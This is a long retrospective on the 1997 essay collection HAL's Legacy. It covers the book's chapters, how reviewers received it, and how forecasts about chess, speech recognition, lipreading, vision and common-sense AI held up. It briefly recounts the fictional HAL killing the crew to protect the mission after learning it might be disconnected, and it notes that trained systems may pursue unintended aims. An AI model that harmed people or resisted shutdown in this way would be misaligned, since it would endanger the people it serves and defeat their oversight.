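# How HAL's Legacy was received in 1997 and how its forecasts and worries have held up

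## The book and Arthur C. Clarke's foreword

*HAL's Legacy: 2001's Computer as Dream and Reality* is a collection of essays about HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. David G. Stork edited it and MIT Press published it. The foreword is by Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick and also wrote a novel of the same name. The contributors, most of them computer scientists, took HAL's abilities more or less one at a time and asked how close real machines had come to each. They were writing in 1996, nearly thirty years after the film, and Clarke had never believed in everything that HAL does on screen. Anyone judging the predictions therefore needs to separate the film's from the book's.

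### HAL and its two birthdays

HAL runs the spaceship Discovery on a voyage to Jupiter with five astronauts aboard, three of them in hibernation. It chats with the two who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, and beats Poole at chess. Then it reports a fault in the AE-35, a unit that keeps the ship in contact with Earth. Bowman goes outside to fetch it, but neither man can find anything wrong. They shut themselves in a small pod to talk privately about disconnecting HAL, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole on the next spacewalk, traps Bowman outside the ship and kills the three hibernating astronauts. Bowman forces his way in through the emergency airlock and disconnects HAL's higher functions one by one. In the *Wired* feature *Happy Birthday, HAL*, Garfinkel (1997) explains the killings as HAL's defence of the mission against two men who were about to jeopardise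 it. Clarke's novel traces the trouble to an earlier conflict in HAL "between truth, and concealment of truth".

HAL became operational on 12 January 1992 in the film and on 12 January 1997 in the novel. Stork chose the novel's date for technical reasons, and the book came out in time for it. According to MIT News' *Scientists, fans mark HAL's birthday*, he told an audience at MIT that nobody would choose a nine-year-old computer for a voyage into space, though he allowed that NASA might. In his opening chapter, reposted online as *HAL Origins*, he adds that engineers could have loaded HAL's software onto a 1997 machine in a few days, so the plot doesn't need an older one. He grants that a film critic might think Kubrick wanted HAL to have a longer life to make its death more moving. The later date was also practical because it had not yet passed in 1996.

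### Stork's plan

Stork was chief scientist at the Ricoh California Research Center and held a consulting post at Stanford University. He worked on pattern recognition, which involves sorting signals such as images and sounds into categories. He had spent years building computer systems for speechreading, or lipreading, an idea he first came across in the pod scene. He told the *Daily Telegraph* that his main motive for the book was aesthetic, and compared the exercise to art historians shedding new light on a painting (*Hal's heir*, 1997).

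Thirteen people wrote chapters for *HAL's Legacy*, and two more gave interviews. The list below gives the contents of the 1998 paperback, with the titles shortened to their subjects.

| Chapter | Subject | Contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HAL and the vision of *2001* | David Stork |
| 2 | Interview: the scientist on the film set | Marvin Minsky |
| 3 | Supercomputer design | David Kuck |
| 4 | Reliable computing | Ravishankar Iyer |
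| 5 | Chess | Murray Campbell |
| 6 | Turning text into speech | Joe Olive |
| 7 | Recognising speech | Ray Kurzweil |
| 8 | Using language | Roger Schank |
| 9 | Common sense | Douglas Lenat |
| 10 | Vision | Azriel Rosenfeld |
| 11 | Speechreading | David Stork |
| 12 | Living and working with machines in space | Donald Norman |
| 13 | Emotions | Rosalind Picard |
| 14 | Planning | David Wilkins |
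| 15 | Interview: computers, science and extraterrestrials | Stephen Wolfram |
| 16 | Ethics: who is to blame when HAL kills | Daniel Dennett |

Minsky, a founder of AI research, advised Kubrick during the filming and, Stork notes, nearly died doing so. Wolfram, who designed the mathematical software Mathematica, recalls in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (1998) that he watched the film again on the evening of his interview and was struck by how emotionally cold it was. Dennett, the only philosopher, asks in the closing chapter what it would take for a computer to be guilty of murder.

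The chapters on single abilities tend to start from a scene in the film and move on to real research. Campbell, who helped build IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, examined the game that HAL wins against Poole. Chess programs of the time scored every position by how good it was for White, and assumed that White would always choose the move leading to the highest score and Black the move leading to the lowest, a rule known as minimax. Because such a program expects the best reply, it has no reason to set traps. HAL sets one by playing a move that looks second-best but leads to a complicated position, in which the reply that seems natural loses the game for Poole. Campbell concluded that HAL plays like a person and knows its opponent, though he conceded that a human style was to be expected, since Kubrick had copied the moves from a game between two people in Hamburg in 1913. He also noticed that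 HAL announces "Queen to Bishop three" where the notation calls for six, which would make this the computer's first error in the film, well before the one about the AE-35. Campbell could not tell whether Kubrick intended it.

Kurzweil, whose company sold dictation software, tested his own product by playing it some of Bowman's lines from the soundtrack. The software had not been exposed to the voice before and had to pick each word or phrase out of forty thousand possibilities. It got them right, and Kurzweil declared that in speech recognition HAL already existed, except that the software needed a short pause between words. The test was small, consisting only of the name "HAL" five times, the word "sure" twice, and two phrases on which he had trained the system beforehand.

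Even a perfect score in speech recognition would not have shown that a computer understood language. Recognition means turning spoken words into the correct text, while understanding means working out what the words mean well enough to answer or act on them. The book treats the two separately. Schank's chapter, as Stork summarizes it, shows how easily recognition can be mistaken for understanding. In its example, a computer could store many recorded stories, play one back whenever it detected a suitable trigger question, and persuade a casual listener that it had followed the conversation.

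The contributors disagreed about how to build a real HAL. Minsky thought that researchers had turned too early to practical problems such as chess and neglected the general principles of learning and reasoning. Wolfram looked for the missing principles in systems whose simple parts produce complicated behaviour, Kurzweil proposed to scan a human brain and copy it, and Lenat wanted to type in what everybody knows. Dennett stressed that a machine would have to explore the world and learn from it. Stork placed himself nearest to Dennett and Lenat. He also wrote that the contributors generally agreed that nothing in principle rules out artificial intelligence. He may have slightly overstated their agreement, since Kurzweil complained in his chapter about fellow authors who predicted that machines would never achieve certain human abilities.

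### Editions

Library catalogues date the book to 1997, but copies were out before then. The announcement for *HAL's Legacy*, a seminar Stork (1997) gave at Stanford, gives October 1996 as the book's release date. Publishers Weekly's *Dave, My Mind is Going* (1996) listed it for January at $22.50.

The same notice, from early December, reported that MIT Press had put an edition on the web, which was still unusual for a publisher. The web edition alternated complete chapters with abstracts of the others, linked to scientific sites and fans' pages about the film, and had a secure form for ordering the printed book. It included Clarke's foreword and the chapters by Campbell and Kurzweil at length.

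The paperback followed in 1998. One reviewer describes it as revised, but its page numbering appears unchanged. The paperback has 384 pages, the same length that a review titled *HAL's Legacy* gives for the hardcover. A library record places Stork's opening chapter (1997) on pages 1 to 12 of the first edition, which fits the paperback, where the second chapter begins on page 15. MIT Press may have made small corrections, but a substantial update would probably have changed the page numbers.

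### What Clarke contributed

Clarke used the foreword to deny an old story about HAL's name. Moving each letter of HAL one place forward in the alphabet gives IBM, which many viewers took for a joke at the company's expense. In *IBM's role in movie 2001 computer*, a letter correcting a trade magazine that had repeated the story, Fish reports that Clarke categorically rejects it and points to a passage he put in his sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*. When someone there asks HAL's creator, Dr. Chandra, whether he meant to be one step ahead of IBM, Chandra calls the idea nonsense and says the name comes from "heuristic algorithmic". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, and an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure.

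Clarke had denied this before. In an earlier book, which Gizmodo quotes, he wrote that IBM had given the filmmakers a lot of help and that he and Kubrick would have changed the name if they had noticed the coincidence. Kubrick also called it a coincidence, according to *HAL and IBM*, a mailing list post by Fehlinger (2001). Fehlinger allows that the two men may have intended the joke and later regretted it. The only evidence against that is their word, though their denial is easy to believe because IBM had helped them.

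Readers of the foreword also report that Clarke chose Urbana, Illinois, as HAL's birthplace in honour of George McVittie, who had taught him at King's College London and later became an astronomer at the University of Illinois there. The IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur C. Clarke* records that Clarke took a first-class degree in physics and mathematics at King's in 1948. By then he had worked on radar during the war and written a 1945 article that set out the idea of communications satellites.

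Clarke's opinions about machine intelligence are known mostly through Stork. Clarke preferred to call what is in the film "visions" rather than predictions. He had doubted that computers would produce natural-sounding speech by 2001, although in 1962 he had heard one at Bell Laboratories sing "Daisy", the song HAL sings as Bowman disconnects it. He also doubted that computers could lipread, but accounts differ on how strongly. Garfinkel writes that Clarke thought it would never be possible, while Stork's opening chapter says only that he found it implausible for 2001. Stork told Garfinkel that Clarke thought the image of a speaker's face contained too little information. Garfinkel also reports that Clarke did not want the lipreading scene in the film, but Kubrick insisted on it for the drama.

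There was some support for Clarke's view. Several speech sounds, including "p", "b" and "m", look nearly the same on the lips, so a lipreader has to guess a good deal from context. Wade Robison, a philosophy professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told Garfinkel that he noticed a student was deaf only when he turned away from her in mid-sentence, and that she then read a question he mouthed silently. The film's scene is harder, because Robison's question was predictable and the student was already talking to him. Stork told Wurth, in *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality*, that he had asked a professional lipreader to try the scene and she could not do it. In a noisy room, his own systems did better with sound and sight together than with sound alone, but he knew of nothing that came close to HAL's performance in silence.

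Clarke, who co-wrote the film, did not expect computers to be able to read lips, although the plot depends on HAL doing so. How well or badly machines read lips is therefore little evidence of his foresight. Clarke's testimony on such points was worth more to the book than his famous name, though the name surely helped. Danny Reviews' *HAL's Legacy* (1997) mentions the foreword and the colour stills together as things that fans of the film would enjoy.

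### From written rules to learning

In 1996 much AI research still relied on knowledge that people entered by hand. The most thorough attempt was Lenat's project, Cyc, which aimed to give a machine common sense, the everyday knowledge that people share and rarely state. After more than thirteen years, its staff had entered over two million assertions. Lenat gave Garfinkel the example that once you are dead, you stay dead. Such facts let Cyc interpret sentences that grammar leaves ambiguous. It could work out that the planes are flying in "Fred saw the planes flying over Zurich" but that Fred is flying in "Fred saw the mountains flying over Zurich", because mountains do not fly. Lenat hoped that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it could begin to read and learn by itself.

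In the chapter that MIT Press republished as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020), Dennett doubted that anyone could finish coding HAL's knowledge by hand, which he estimated would take hundreds of "person-centuries". He thought a robot that learned as a child does was more likely to succeed. Speech researchers had already made some progress with another kind of learning. Some of the methods in Kurzweil's chapter build statistical models of words from large collections of recorded speech.

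Deep learning, the leading method in AI since the 2010s, carries that approach much further. It uses an artificial neural network made of many layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. To train the network, a computer runs an example through it, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts all the weights slightly to shrink the error, repeating this for an enormous number of examples. A large language model, the basis of today's chatbots and AI agents, is a network that developers first train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast body of text, and then train to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

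Training pushes such a model's weights to somehow reflect the fact that mountains stay where they are, even though nobody tells it so, because this helps it predict how a story about Fred and Zurich continues. The knowledge ends up spread across billions of numbers, so programmers can't look it up as they could an assertion in Cyc. The same is true of any aims the system acquires. In Clarke's telling, HAL's makers gave it conflicting orders, but a trained system may pursue aims that its developers neither wrote down nor intended. Researchers call this misalignment.

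## What reviewers and teachers made of it

*HAL's Legacy* attracted reviewers from well outside computer science. Wallich's *Remembrance of Future Past* (1997) reviewed it for *Scientific American*, and Gary K. Wolfe reviewed it for the science fiction magazine *Locus*. Reviewers generally liked the book, and even the most critical one praised a few chapters.

### The verdicts

The earliest praise came from a book-trade magazine, Kirkus Reviews (1996), which recommended the book for its account of AI and called it "not bad as film criticism either". Its reviewer liked the language chapters best. In them, Kurzweil expects people to give computers spoken orders by 2001, while Olive and Schank stress how hard it will be to make a computer understand what it says.

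In January 1997 Danny Yee, who publishes reviews on his own website, recommended the book even to people who had never seen the film. He thought the contributors balanced speculation and fact well, because they mostly wrote about what machines could already do or could do without a revolutionary advance. He blamed the film's mistakes about AI more on the discipline than on Clarke and Kubrick. An episode of the University of Houston's *Engines* series drew a similar lesson from the book, that early AI researchers had been far too optimistic. Campbell's chess chapter, reposted with *HAL Origins*, contains a good example. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in the late 1950s that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years, and he was off by at least thirty years.

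Wilson (1997), in *HAL's Legacy and Large-Scale Software Design*, recommended the book to the programmers who read *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. His favourite chapters were Campbell's and Schank's, which he thought made the same point. HAL's trap depends on a guess about what Poole is thinking, and Schank argues that nobody can follow a conversation without some grasp of what the other person wants. Wilson was scathing about Lenat and didn't pretend to be impartial. He recalled that when he studied AI in the mid-1980s, his fellow students measured bogusness in "milli-Lenats". He picked out a common-sense assertion, that people who risk injury for recreation are adventurous, and asked whether Cyc's staff had added it methodically or because a demonstration would have failed without it. The question was fair, because a system patched to get through its demonstrations may fail on cases its staff didn't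 anticipate.

The warmest review was by a language teacher. In *Review of HAL's Legacy*, Hubbard (1997) valued the book because its authors had spent much of their lives making computers more like people, and because HAL gave them a common subject. He described Cyc with respect and compared its "microtheories", or bundles of related knowledge, to the mental scripts in psychologists' models of human thought.

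Pham's *Dave, Stop, I'm Afraid*, written for the Silicon Valley weekly *Metro* in February 1997, was a mixed review. He found erudite discussions in what looked like a coffee-table book. He enjoyed Picard's chapter on emotions and thought the Wolfram interview was the liveliest of all. In it, Wolfram told Stork that software on general-purpose machines keeps replacing special-purpose hardware. Pham concluded that people would someday carry one pocket computer that served as phone, pager, alarm clock, satellite navigator and health monitor. But he found a good part of the book as dull as a first-year computing textbook, and thought Stork should have stopped the academic contributors from repeating their premises.

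Bret Dawson wrote the hostile review, for the Canadian magazine Quill and Quire in August 1997. Deep Blue had by then beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and publishers were rushing out books on AI, five of which Dawson reviewed together. He found *HAL's Legacy* defensive, overcautious and snobbish, apart from a few "gems" that he did not name. He much preferred James Trefil's *Are We Unique?*, which argues that nobody will ever duplicate a human-style mind in silicon, and he even preferred a book whose author claimed to have invented a conscious android.

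### HAL as a frame

Pham thought HAL worked as a point of reference but hampered the book as its central idea, because some contributors plainly had little to say about the film. Yee thought the links to HAL were substantial and pointed out that the film had inspired many of the contributors. That does not quite answer Pham's objection, since a contributor could be inspired by the film and still have little to say about it.

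HAL's name is easy to add to a title, and at least six of the sixteen chapter titles include it. A better test of a chapter's connection to the film is whether its argument needs the film. Campbell's does, because it rests on a particular move in a particular game. Kurzweil's mostly does not. He quotes Poole asking whether a 9000 series computer has ever made an error, "has there?", to show that a listener can tell only from context whether the last word is "there" or "their", but he could have found such words in any conversation. Kuck opens by asking, with HAL in mind, what design would suit a machine that both controls a spaceship and discusses psychology with the crew, but his answer depends on trends in hardware, and Wilson found the chapter rather dry. Pham was right about some of the chapters, but not about the best ones.

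The scientists also help explain the film, so the compliment from Kirkus about film criticism seems deserved. Stork points out that buttons cover the pods' controls, where one screen with software controls would have been enough, and that a bulky camera clicks its shutter. He infers that Kubrick and Clarke, like nearly everyone in the 1960s, did not realise that software is general-purpose and can be separated from the machine it runs on. Pham enjoyed the same idea in the Wolfram interview.

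Dawson objected more to the tone. He noticed writer after writer praising Kubrick for not stooping to the ray guns and explosions of *Star Trek*, and suspected that they were afraid of being mistaken for its fans. Stork's opening chapter partly supports him. Stork spends a long paragraph on the mistakes in a typical space battle, such as visible laser beams and billowing smoke in a vacuum, then justifies analysing the science in a film at all, which is certainly defensive. But he also writes that science fantasy can get the science wrong and still succeed as art, and he admits that Kubrick cheated here and there. Kubrick made the stars drift past Discovery because the ship looked too static otherwise, and he lit the side of the ship that the sun would have left dark.

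The charge of overcaution is harder to support. According to Hubbard, Kurzweil describes a plan to copy the brain, possibly including a person's memories, and calls it a "modest extrapolation of current trends".

### Whether lay readers could follow it

The publisher described the chapters as "nontechnical", and Publishers Weekly used the same word. Hubbard found the language mostly free of jargon. Leitl (1997), who came across the book in a shop, called it "highly readable" on the mailing list of the Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. But Hubbard had worked on language-teaching software since 1984, and he and the Extropians were more familiar with technology than most general readers.

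Brian Clegg gave the book three stars in a 2014 review because he found it a touch too academic and too full of fiddly details for a general reader, though a delight for anyone who loved the film. In 2017 a Goodreads reviewer complained that most chapters were probably too technical for lay people and not technical enough for AI students.

Kurzweil's chapter shows how both opinions are possible. It opens with the phrase "how to wreck a nice beach", which sounds almost exactly like "how to recognize speech". He then describes a 1963 program that found four possible meanings in "Time flies like an arrow", including an order to time flies the way an arrow would and a statement that insects called time flies are fond of arrows. Anyone can enjoy these examples, but a few pages later he is explaining spectrograms, which plot the strength of each frequency in a sound over time, and formants, the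 resonant frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another. He defines the terms, so a patient reader could keep up, but someone who had bought the book for the colour stills might well have stopped reading there.

Clegg did not lower his rating because of the book's age, and thought it had dated in places but "surprisingly little". That may be partly because the chapters he singled out, Minsky's memories of the film set and an analysis of an old chess game, cover subjects that do not date quickly. He was also writing before large language models reached the public, when the problems that the contributors found hardest, language understanding and common sense, still looked hard. The Goodreads reader of 2017 was less forgiving about chess, and noted that the contributors had failed to foresee Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, the year the book was published. In September 2022,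 about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, another Goodreads reader remarked that few people in 1997 had expected AI to become as advanced as it already was, and gave Apple's voice assistant Siri as the example.

### The film's warning

Dawson also complained that the contributors had missed the point of the film, which he took to be partly a fable about the dangers of technology. He likewise criticised James Bailey's *After Thought* for celebrating software that finds patterns in data without considering its more sinister uses, such as searching children's medical records to predict who will develop heart disease. The other reviewers did not share his complaint about *HAL's Legacy*. Kirkus Reviews, Yee, Hubbard, Pham and Wilson each mentioned its treatment of ethics in a few words, and none asked for more.

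Dawson was only partly right. Dennett's closing chapter is about the killings, and in the opening chapter Stork asks whether it was immoral to disconnect HAL without a trial. Summarising Iyer's chapter on how to make computers reliable, Stork warns that engineers have better methods for hardware than for software. Stork also repeats Poole's comment that talk of a computer without errors sounds like "famous last words". Wilkins argues, as the Kirkus reviewer noted, that programmers cannot prepare a computer for every eventuality.

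Still, the book says little about danger, and it discusses blame only for deaths that have already happened. Stork asks whether the public's fears of computers in the 1960s came true, but he moves straight on to chess, contrasting Poole's calm when he loses with the anger people felt at the time at the idea of a computer champion. Readers who wanted to know how to stop a machine like HAL from killing anyone had to look mainly to the chapter on reliability.

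### Language tutors and classrooms

Hubbard taught linguistics at Stanford and ran part of its English programme for foreign students, and he read the book for its relevance to his own profession. Language students then used computers mainly to explore the web and email people, or to work through multimedia programs with exercises, stories and games. Hubbard thought they would soon also be able to practise by talking to a virtual person.

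He drew the parts of this tutor from different chapters of the book. Bell Labs, where Olive worked, had an animated head whose lips, jaw and tongue moved in time with synthetic speech, and programs could already identify a speaker by voice. Speech recognition worked well on restricted subjects, and Kurzweil expected the restrictions to disappear within a decade. Adding a view of the speaker's face cut recognition errors by 10 to 50 per cent. Rosenfeld reported that computers could recognise six emotions from facial expressions, and Picard described how they might detect frustration from someone's voice and heart rate.

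Hubbard relied on Schank for the conversation itself. He reports that Schank thought a computer could hold HAL's conversations without faking it, if programmers built it from specialized parts that each handled one kind of situation. Wilson had taken Schank for a pessimist, but the two readings are compatible. Schank doubted that a program could understand everything said to it, and a tutor that only had to help a student practise ordering a meal would not have needed that ability.

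Hubbard's plan relied on separate demonstrations, but he did not discuss how anyone would combine them. Language learners' speech is also hard for software to recognise. Kurzweil explains that a recogniser narrows down what it has heard by using the word orders a language allows, and beginners often get word order wrong. Hubbard conceded that the first tutors would have a limited range of prepared responses, but he expected people to be used to talking with such programs within a few years. It took longer than that, but chatbots based on large language models now converse in many languages without a separate specialist for each situation.

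Hubbard's doubts have held up better than his timetable. He asked whether such programs would improve language learning or were "merely going to give the illusion of enhancing it", and he told teachers to start thinking about how the programs were supposed to improve it. A student can practice with a fluent, patient conversation partner and still keep making the same mistakes.

There is little evidence that anyone taught from the book. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The History of Computing* (2004) lists the materials for a spring course at MIT that opened with an excerpt from the film. The students read Herbert Simon and other AI pioneers, but *HAL's Legacy* is not on the list, even though MIT's own press had published it. Nipissing University's *General course information* (2011) describes a course in Ontario on how writers and filmmakers represent AI. Its set texts include Clarke's novel, Karel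 Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, and its films include *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. A faculty page at the University of Central Arkansas carries the text of Dennett's chapter. Someone may have posted it for a class, and it would suit one because it can be read on its own and gives students something to argue about.

The best-documented teaching is Stork's own. On 17 January 1997, five days after HAL's birthday in the novel, he lectured to Stanford's Seminar on People, Computers, and Design. He alternated clips from the film with examples of current research, kept the talk non-technical, and promised the audience that they would never see the film the same way again. Stork made the same promise in *The HAL 9000 Computer and the Vision of 2001* (2001), his keynote address to the Winter Simulation Conference. By then he had also presented a public television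 documentary on the subject, and he now opened by asking where HAL was, since it was 2001.

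## How the forecasts of machine ability turned out

Stork said that by 2001 real machines had overtaken those in the film in chess, hardware and graphics, but had fallen far short in speech, language, vision, lipreading, planning and common sense. The film also missed some trends entirely. Nobody in it has a laptop, and HAL is as large as a school bus.

The book has to be judged on its contributors' own forecasts, not the film's. When 2001 arrived without HAL, the film looked too optimistic, but Stork looked right, because he had written in the opening chapter in 1996 that there was "no chance" of AI at HAL's level by then.

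Stork's two assessments are also inconsistent. In *HAL Origins* he lists speech and planning, along with hardware and chess, as areas where computers had met or surpassed HAL. Five years later he listed both as failures, although computers had not got worse at them. He may have had narrower skills in mind the first time, or meant HAL's voice rather than its hearing the second time. *HAL Origins* is also inconsistent on planning, since a few pages earlier he says that computers are not particularly good at it and neither was HAL.

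The documentary he made for public television, *2001: HAL's Legacy*, also compared reality with the film. *Hal's Legacy* (2025), a look back at the book and the documentary in the online magazine Mindplex, describes the program as 56 minutes of film clips alternating with interviews and demonstrations from laboratories at MIT, NASA and IBM. Near the start, Clarke admits that AI had lagged because human thinking proved more complicated than anyone foresaw.

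Clarke did guess the right method for building AI, though he expected it about thirty years too soon. In his novel, HAL becomes possible in the 1980s, once "neural networks could be generated automatically" and artificial brains could be grown much as a human brain develops. *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (2001), an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, said that such networks had never attracted a wide following because companies found them hard to use. The leading AI systems are now all neural networks.

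Stork wrote an article for HAL's twenty-fifth birthday, which by the film's date fell in January 2017. His employer, the chip company Rambus, quotes it at length. He reported that deep learning networks trained on hundreds of millions of examples could recognise objects and actions and give simple descriptions of scenes, and that they outperformed human experts in some applications. He complained that whenever a machine mastered something, people decided it wasn't true AI. In the version reposted as *Happy (belated) 25th Birthday, HAL!* (2017), he also softened his criticism of HAL's size by comparing its enormous "brain room" to modern server farms. That seems fair, since a chatbot used on a phone usually runs on a very large computer somewhere else.

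### Chess

Stork thought in 1996 that the world's best chess player would soon be a computer, perhaps by 2001. He was more cautious with Wurth, predicting that by then computers would beat all but two or three people. Campbell expected contests between people and machines to end in the twenty-first century. He wrote that strong human players would have a chance until computers could reason.

He had good reason to be cautious. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996 but lost the match, and in the last game it let its pieces become trapped because it had not recognised the danger many moves earlier. In May 1997, a few months after the book appeared, it won the rematch. Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* reports that Kasparov accused IBM of cheating. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) gives technical reasons for the win, including a chip built to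 search chess positions, many processors working in parallel, deeper searches of critical lines, and a complex formula for scoring positions.

Kasparov won one game of the rematch, so Campbell's remark about strong players still held in 1997. It no longer holds, because better search and scoring have made chess programs far stronger than any person. This did not require the kind of general reasoning that Campbell had in mind.

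Dr. Dobb's misquoted Campbell's other forecast. It added the bracketed word to his statement that people were still decades away from a "[chess] computer" with HAL's capabilities. Campbell was writing about a computer with all of HAL's capabilities, and he was right.

He was more interested in whether a machine would ever set a trap for a particular opponent, as HAL does, which Deep Blue did not do. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) presented Maia, a neural network trained on millions of online games to predict the move a person of a given strength would make, including mistakes. A program that can predict which mistake Poole is likely to make has most of what it needs to set HAL's trap.

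Campbell told AI Business, in *25 Years Ago Today*, that machine learning had driven most of the progress since 1997. Go, for example, has too many possible positions for Deep Blue's kind of search to work. The first two moves of a chess game can produce 400 positions, while the first two stones on a Go board's 361 points can be placed in 361 × 360 = 129,960 ways. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to judge positions by studying expert games and playing against itself.

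### Kurzweil's list

Kurzweil made more forecasts with specific dates than any other contributor to the book, and most of them concern speech. The table combines the forecasts in his chapter with those Hubbard lists.

| Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous dictation in special fields such as law and medicine | 1997–98 | On time. Dragon Systems sold a general-purpose program in 1997 |
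| Dictation of business English, about 97 per cent accurate, with no training to the speaker's voice | Early 1998 | Late. Dragon's software needed training until 2006 |
| A written transcript of a film from its soundtrack | 2001 | Late. YouTube introduced automatic captions in 2009, with many errors |
| Translating telephones in common use | By 2010 | Late. Microsoft offered a preview of translated Skype calls in December 2014 |
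| A computer with the raw speed of the human brain | Around 2020 | Early, by his own estimate of the brain |
| A map of the human brain's circuits | By 2050 | Open. Researchers completed a fruit fly's in 2024 |

Kurzweil was right about what people would use, but his dates were usually five to ten years too early. Garfinkel was just as hopeful, and concluded in January 1997 that computers should match HAL's speech recognition by 2001. Both knew of working prototypes. Dragon's founder, Janet Baker, had a laboratory system that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and Kurzweil's system could follow a thousand spoken commands for Microsoft Word. Going from these prototypes to recognising any speaker on any subject was a much bigger step than it looked.

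Recognisers have passed 97 per cent accuracy only for some kinds of speech. According to Nvidia's published figures, its Canary-Qwen model, released in July 2025, gets about 1.6 per cent of words wrong in clearly read audiobooks and about 10 per cent wrong in recordings of meetings. Mindplex calls speech recognition "essentially solved", which is true of dictation but overstated for people talking over one another. HAL's task was easier than transcribing a meeting, because it mostly had to understand two calm men in a quiet ship.

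Kurzweil's forecast about computing power rested on a short calculation. He took a hundred billion neurons, gave each a thousand connections, and assumed that every connection performs two hundred calculations a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

Dedicated machines of the time could simulate about 2 × 10⁹, ten million times fewer than his figure for the brain. He estimated that the computing power available for a given price grew 16,000-fold every ten years. At that rate the gap would close in about seventeen years, so his forecast of "around 2020" allowed a few extra years. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest supercomputer of 2020, performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, roughly twenty times his figure for the brain.

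His growth rate was far too high, though. The speed of the fastest supercomputer rose about 400,000-fold between 1997 and 2020, whereas his rate implied a rise of billions-fold. The forecast still came true because he had started from a modest machine and governments were willing to pay for enormous ones. He also acknowledged that his figure for the brain might be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and warned that speed alone would not produce intelligence.

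The book was more pessimistic about HAL's voice. Stork wrote that a machine would have to understand what it was saying before it could speak convincingly, and Olive also listed understanding among the problems still to be solved. But speech synthesizers that learn stress and rhythm from recordings can now read a page aloud naturally without being able to answer a question about it.

### Lipreading and vision

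In a radio piece for the film's fiftieth anniversary, *2001: A Space Odyssey at 50* (2018), Stork counts HAL's lipreading among the things the film got right, because he and his colleagues "built such a lipreading computer". In 1997 he had told Wurth that his system was the best in the world but "not as good as HAL". The earlier remark is more accurate, since his systems depended on sound as well as sight.

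Deep learning enabled machines to read lips without sound. *Lip Reading Sentences in the Wild* (Chung and colleagues, 2017) trained a network on BBC television programmes. The network got about half the words right from the picture alone, while a professional lipreader given the same sort of clips got about a quarter. *Conformers are All You Need for Visual Speech Recognition* (Chang and colleagues at Google, 2023) reduced the error to 12.8 per cent of words on a collection of TED talks. That is good enough to follow a conversation, and it refutes Clarke's doubt that a face carries enough information. HAL's task was still harder, because HAL watched two men in profile through a window, whereas TED speakers talk clearly to an audience.

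Rosenfeld made the book's boldest forecast about vision. According to Hubbard, he expected that by 2001 computers would reliably recognise facial expressions, some postures and gestures, and a wide variety of objects and actions. The state of the field in 1997 gave little reason to expect this. Stork told Wurth that computers could not even recognise a hand reliably. Takeo Kanade, who directed the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, told Garfinkel that he could probably write a program to notice that Bowman had left the ship without his helmet if someone told him what the helmet looked like and its colour, but he could not write one to recognise helmets in general. In 2001 Stork still listed vision as a failure. Computers became good at naming objects in ordinary photographs only after 2012, when deep networks began to win the field's main competition.

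Stork erred in the other direction. He suspected that describing any scene, whether a fishing village at dusk or a crowded railway station, would be one of the last mental tasks that computers did well. Chatbots can now describe almost any photograph, and they could do so before they could do many other things.

Mindplex also calls computer vision essentially solved, but describing photographs is only part of what HAL does with its cameras. Building a single system that does all of HAL's visual tasks and copes with unfamiliar surroundings is harder. Garfinkel pointed out in 1997 that researchers could build a separate vision system for each task, but not one that did all this.

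### Cyc and the date that kept moving

An earlier failure led Lenat to Cyc. For his doctorate he had written a program called Automatic Mathematician, which tried changes to itself and kept the interesting ones. Over hundreds of runs it discovered addition, multiplication and prime numbers, but it always stopped working after a few hours because it had changed a part of itself that it needed. Lenat concluded that a program must already know a great deal before it can learn more, and he called supplying that knowledge "priming the pump."

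In 1983 Douglas Lenat thought that ten years of priming would be enough for Cyc to start learning English by itself. A few years later he expected the turning point around the end of 1994. In January 1997 he told Garfinkel, "I'd like to say we will get there by 2001", and added that Cyc would then be making surprising discoveries as a full member of a research group. In June 2001 his staff in Texas were still teaching Cyc by hand.

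Stanford Magazine reported that many sceptics still said the project would not work, partly because few had seen it in action. It also reported that Lenat's company planned to release a free, smaller version called OpenCyc. Nils Nilsson, a retired Stanford computer scientist, told the magazine that most researchers were working on common sense piece by piece and that he knew of nobody but Lenat trying to master all of it. In a later talk, *Computers versus Common Sense*, Lenat asked "where the heck is HAL?" and again answered that computers lacked the millions of things everyone knows.

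By 2016, when MIT Technology Review published *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, Cyc had found some commercial uses, but neural networks dominated the field. The magazine added that deep learning was not good at common sense either, which was reasonable at the time. Lenat died in 2023, and Cyc never became the independent learner he had promised. He missed all three of his forecast dates, but he was right that machines needed an enormous stock of unstated knowledge before they could hold a conversation. They got that knowledge from text.

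### Four to four hundred years

Minsky's forecast is the most quoted in the book. He thought that people could have something like HAL in between four and four hundred years, which, counting from 1996, means between 2000 and 2396. Nobody alive in 1996 could have seen the forecast fail unless something like HAL had appeared before 2000. The *Daily Telegraph* reports a further condition, that researchers would have to work really hard. Even if HAL did not exist by 2396, a defender of the forecast could therefore say that researchers had not worked hard enough.

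The range was probably an old joke about how little anyone knew, and he may not have meant it as a forecast. Dr. Dobb's says he was echoing a 1960s prediction by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and the University of Houston programme credits McCarthy with the same range. In a conversation that Ireson-Paine reproduces, Minsky gives 100 to 500 years for machines to catch up with human intelligence and pass it. That range is more informative, because it would be wrong if machines caught up this century.

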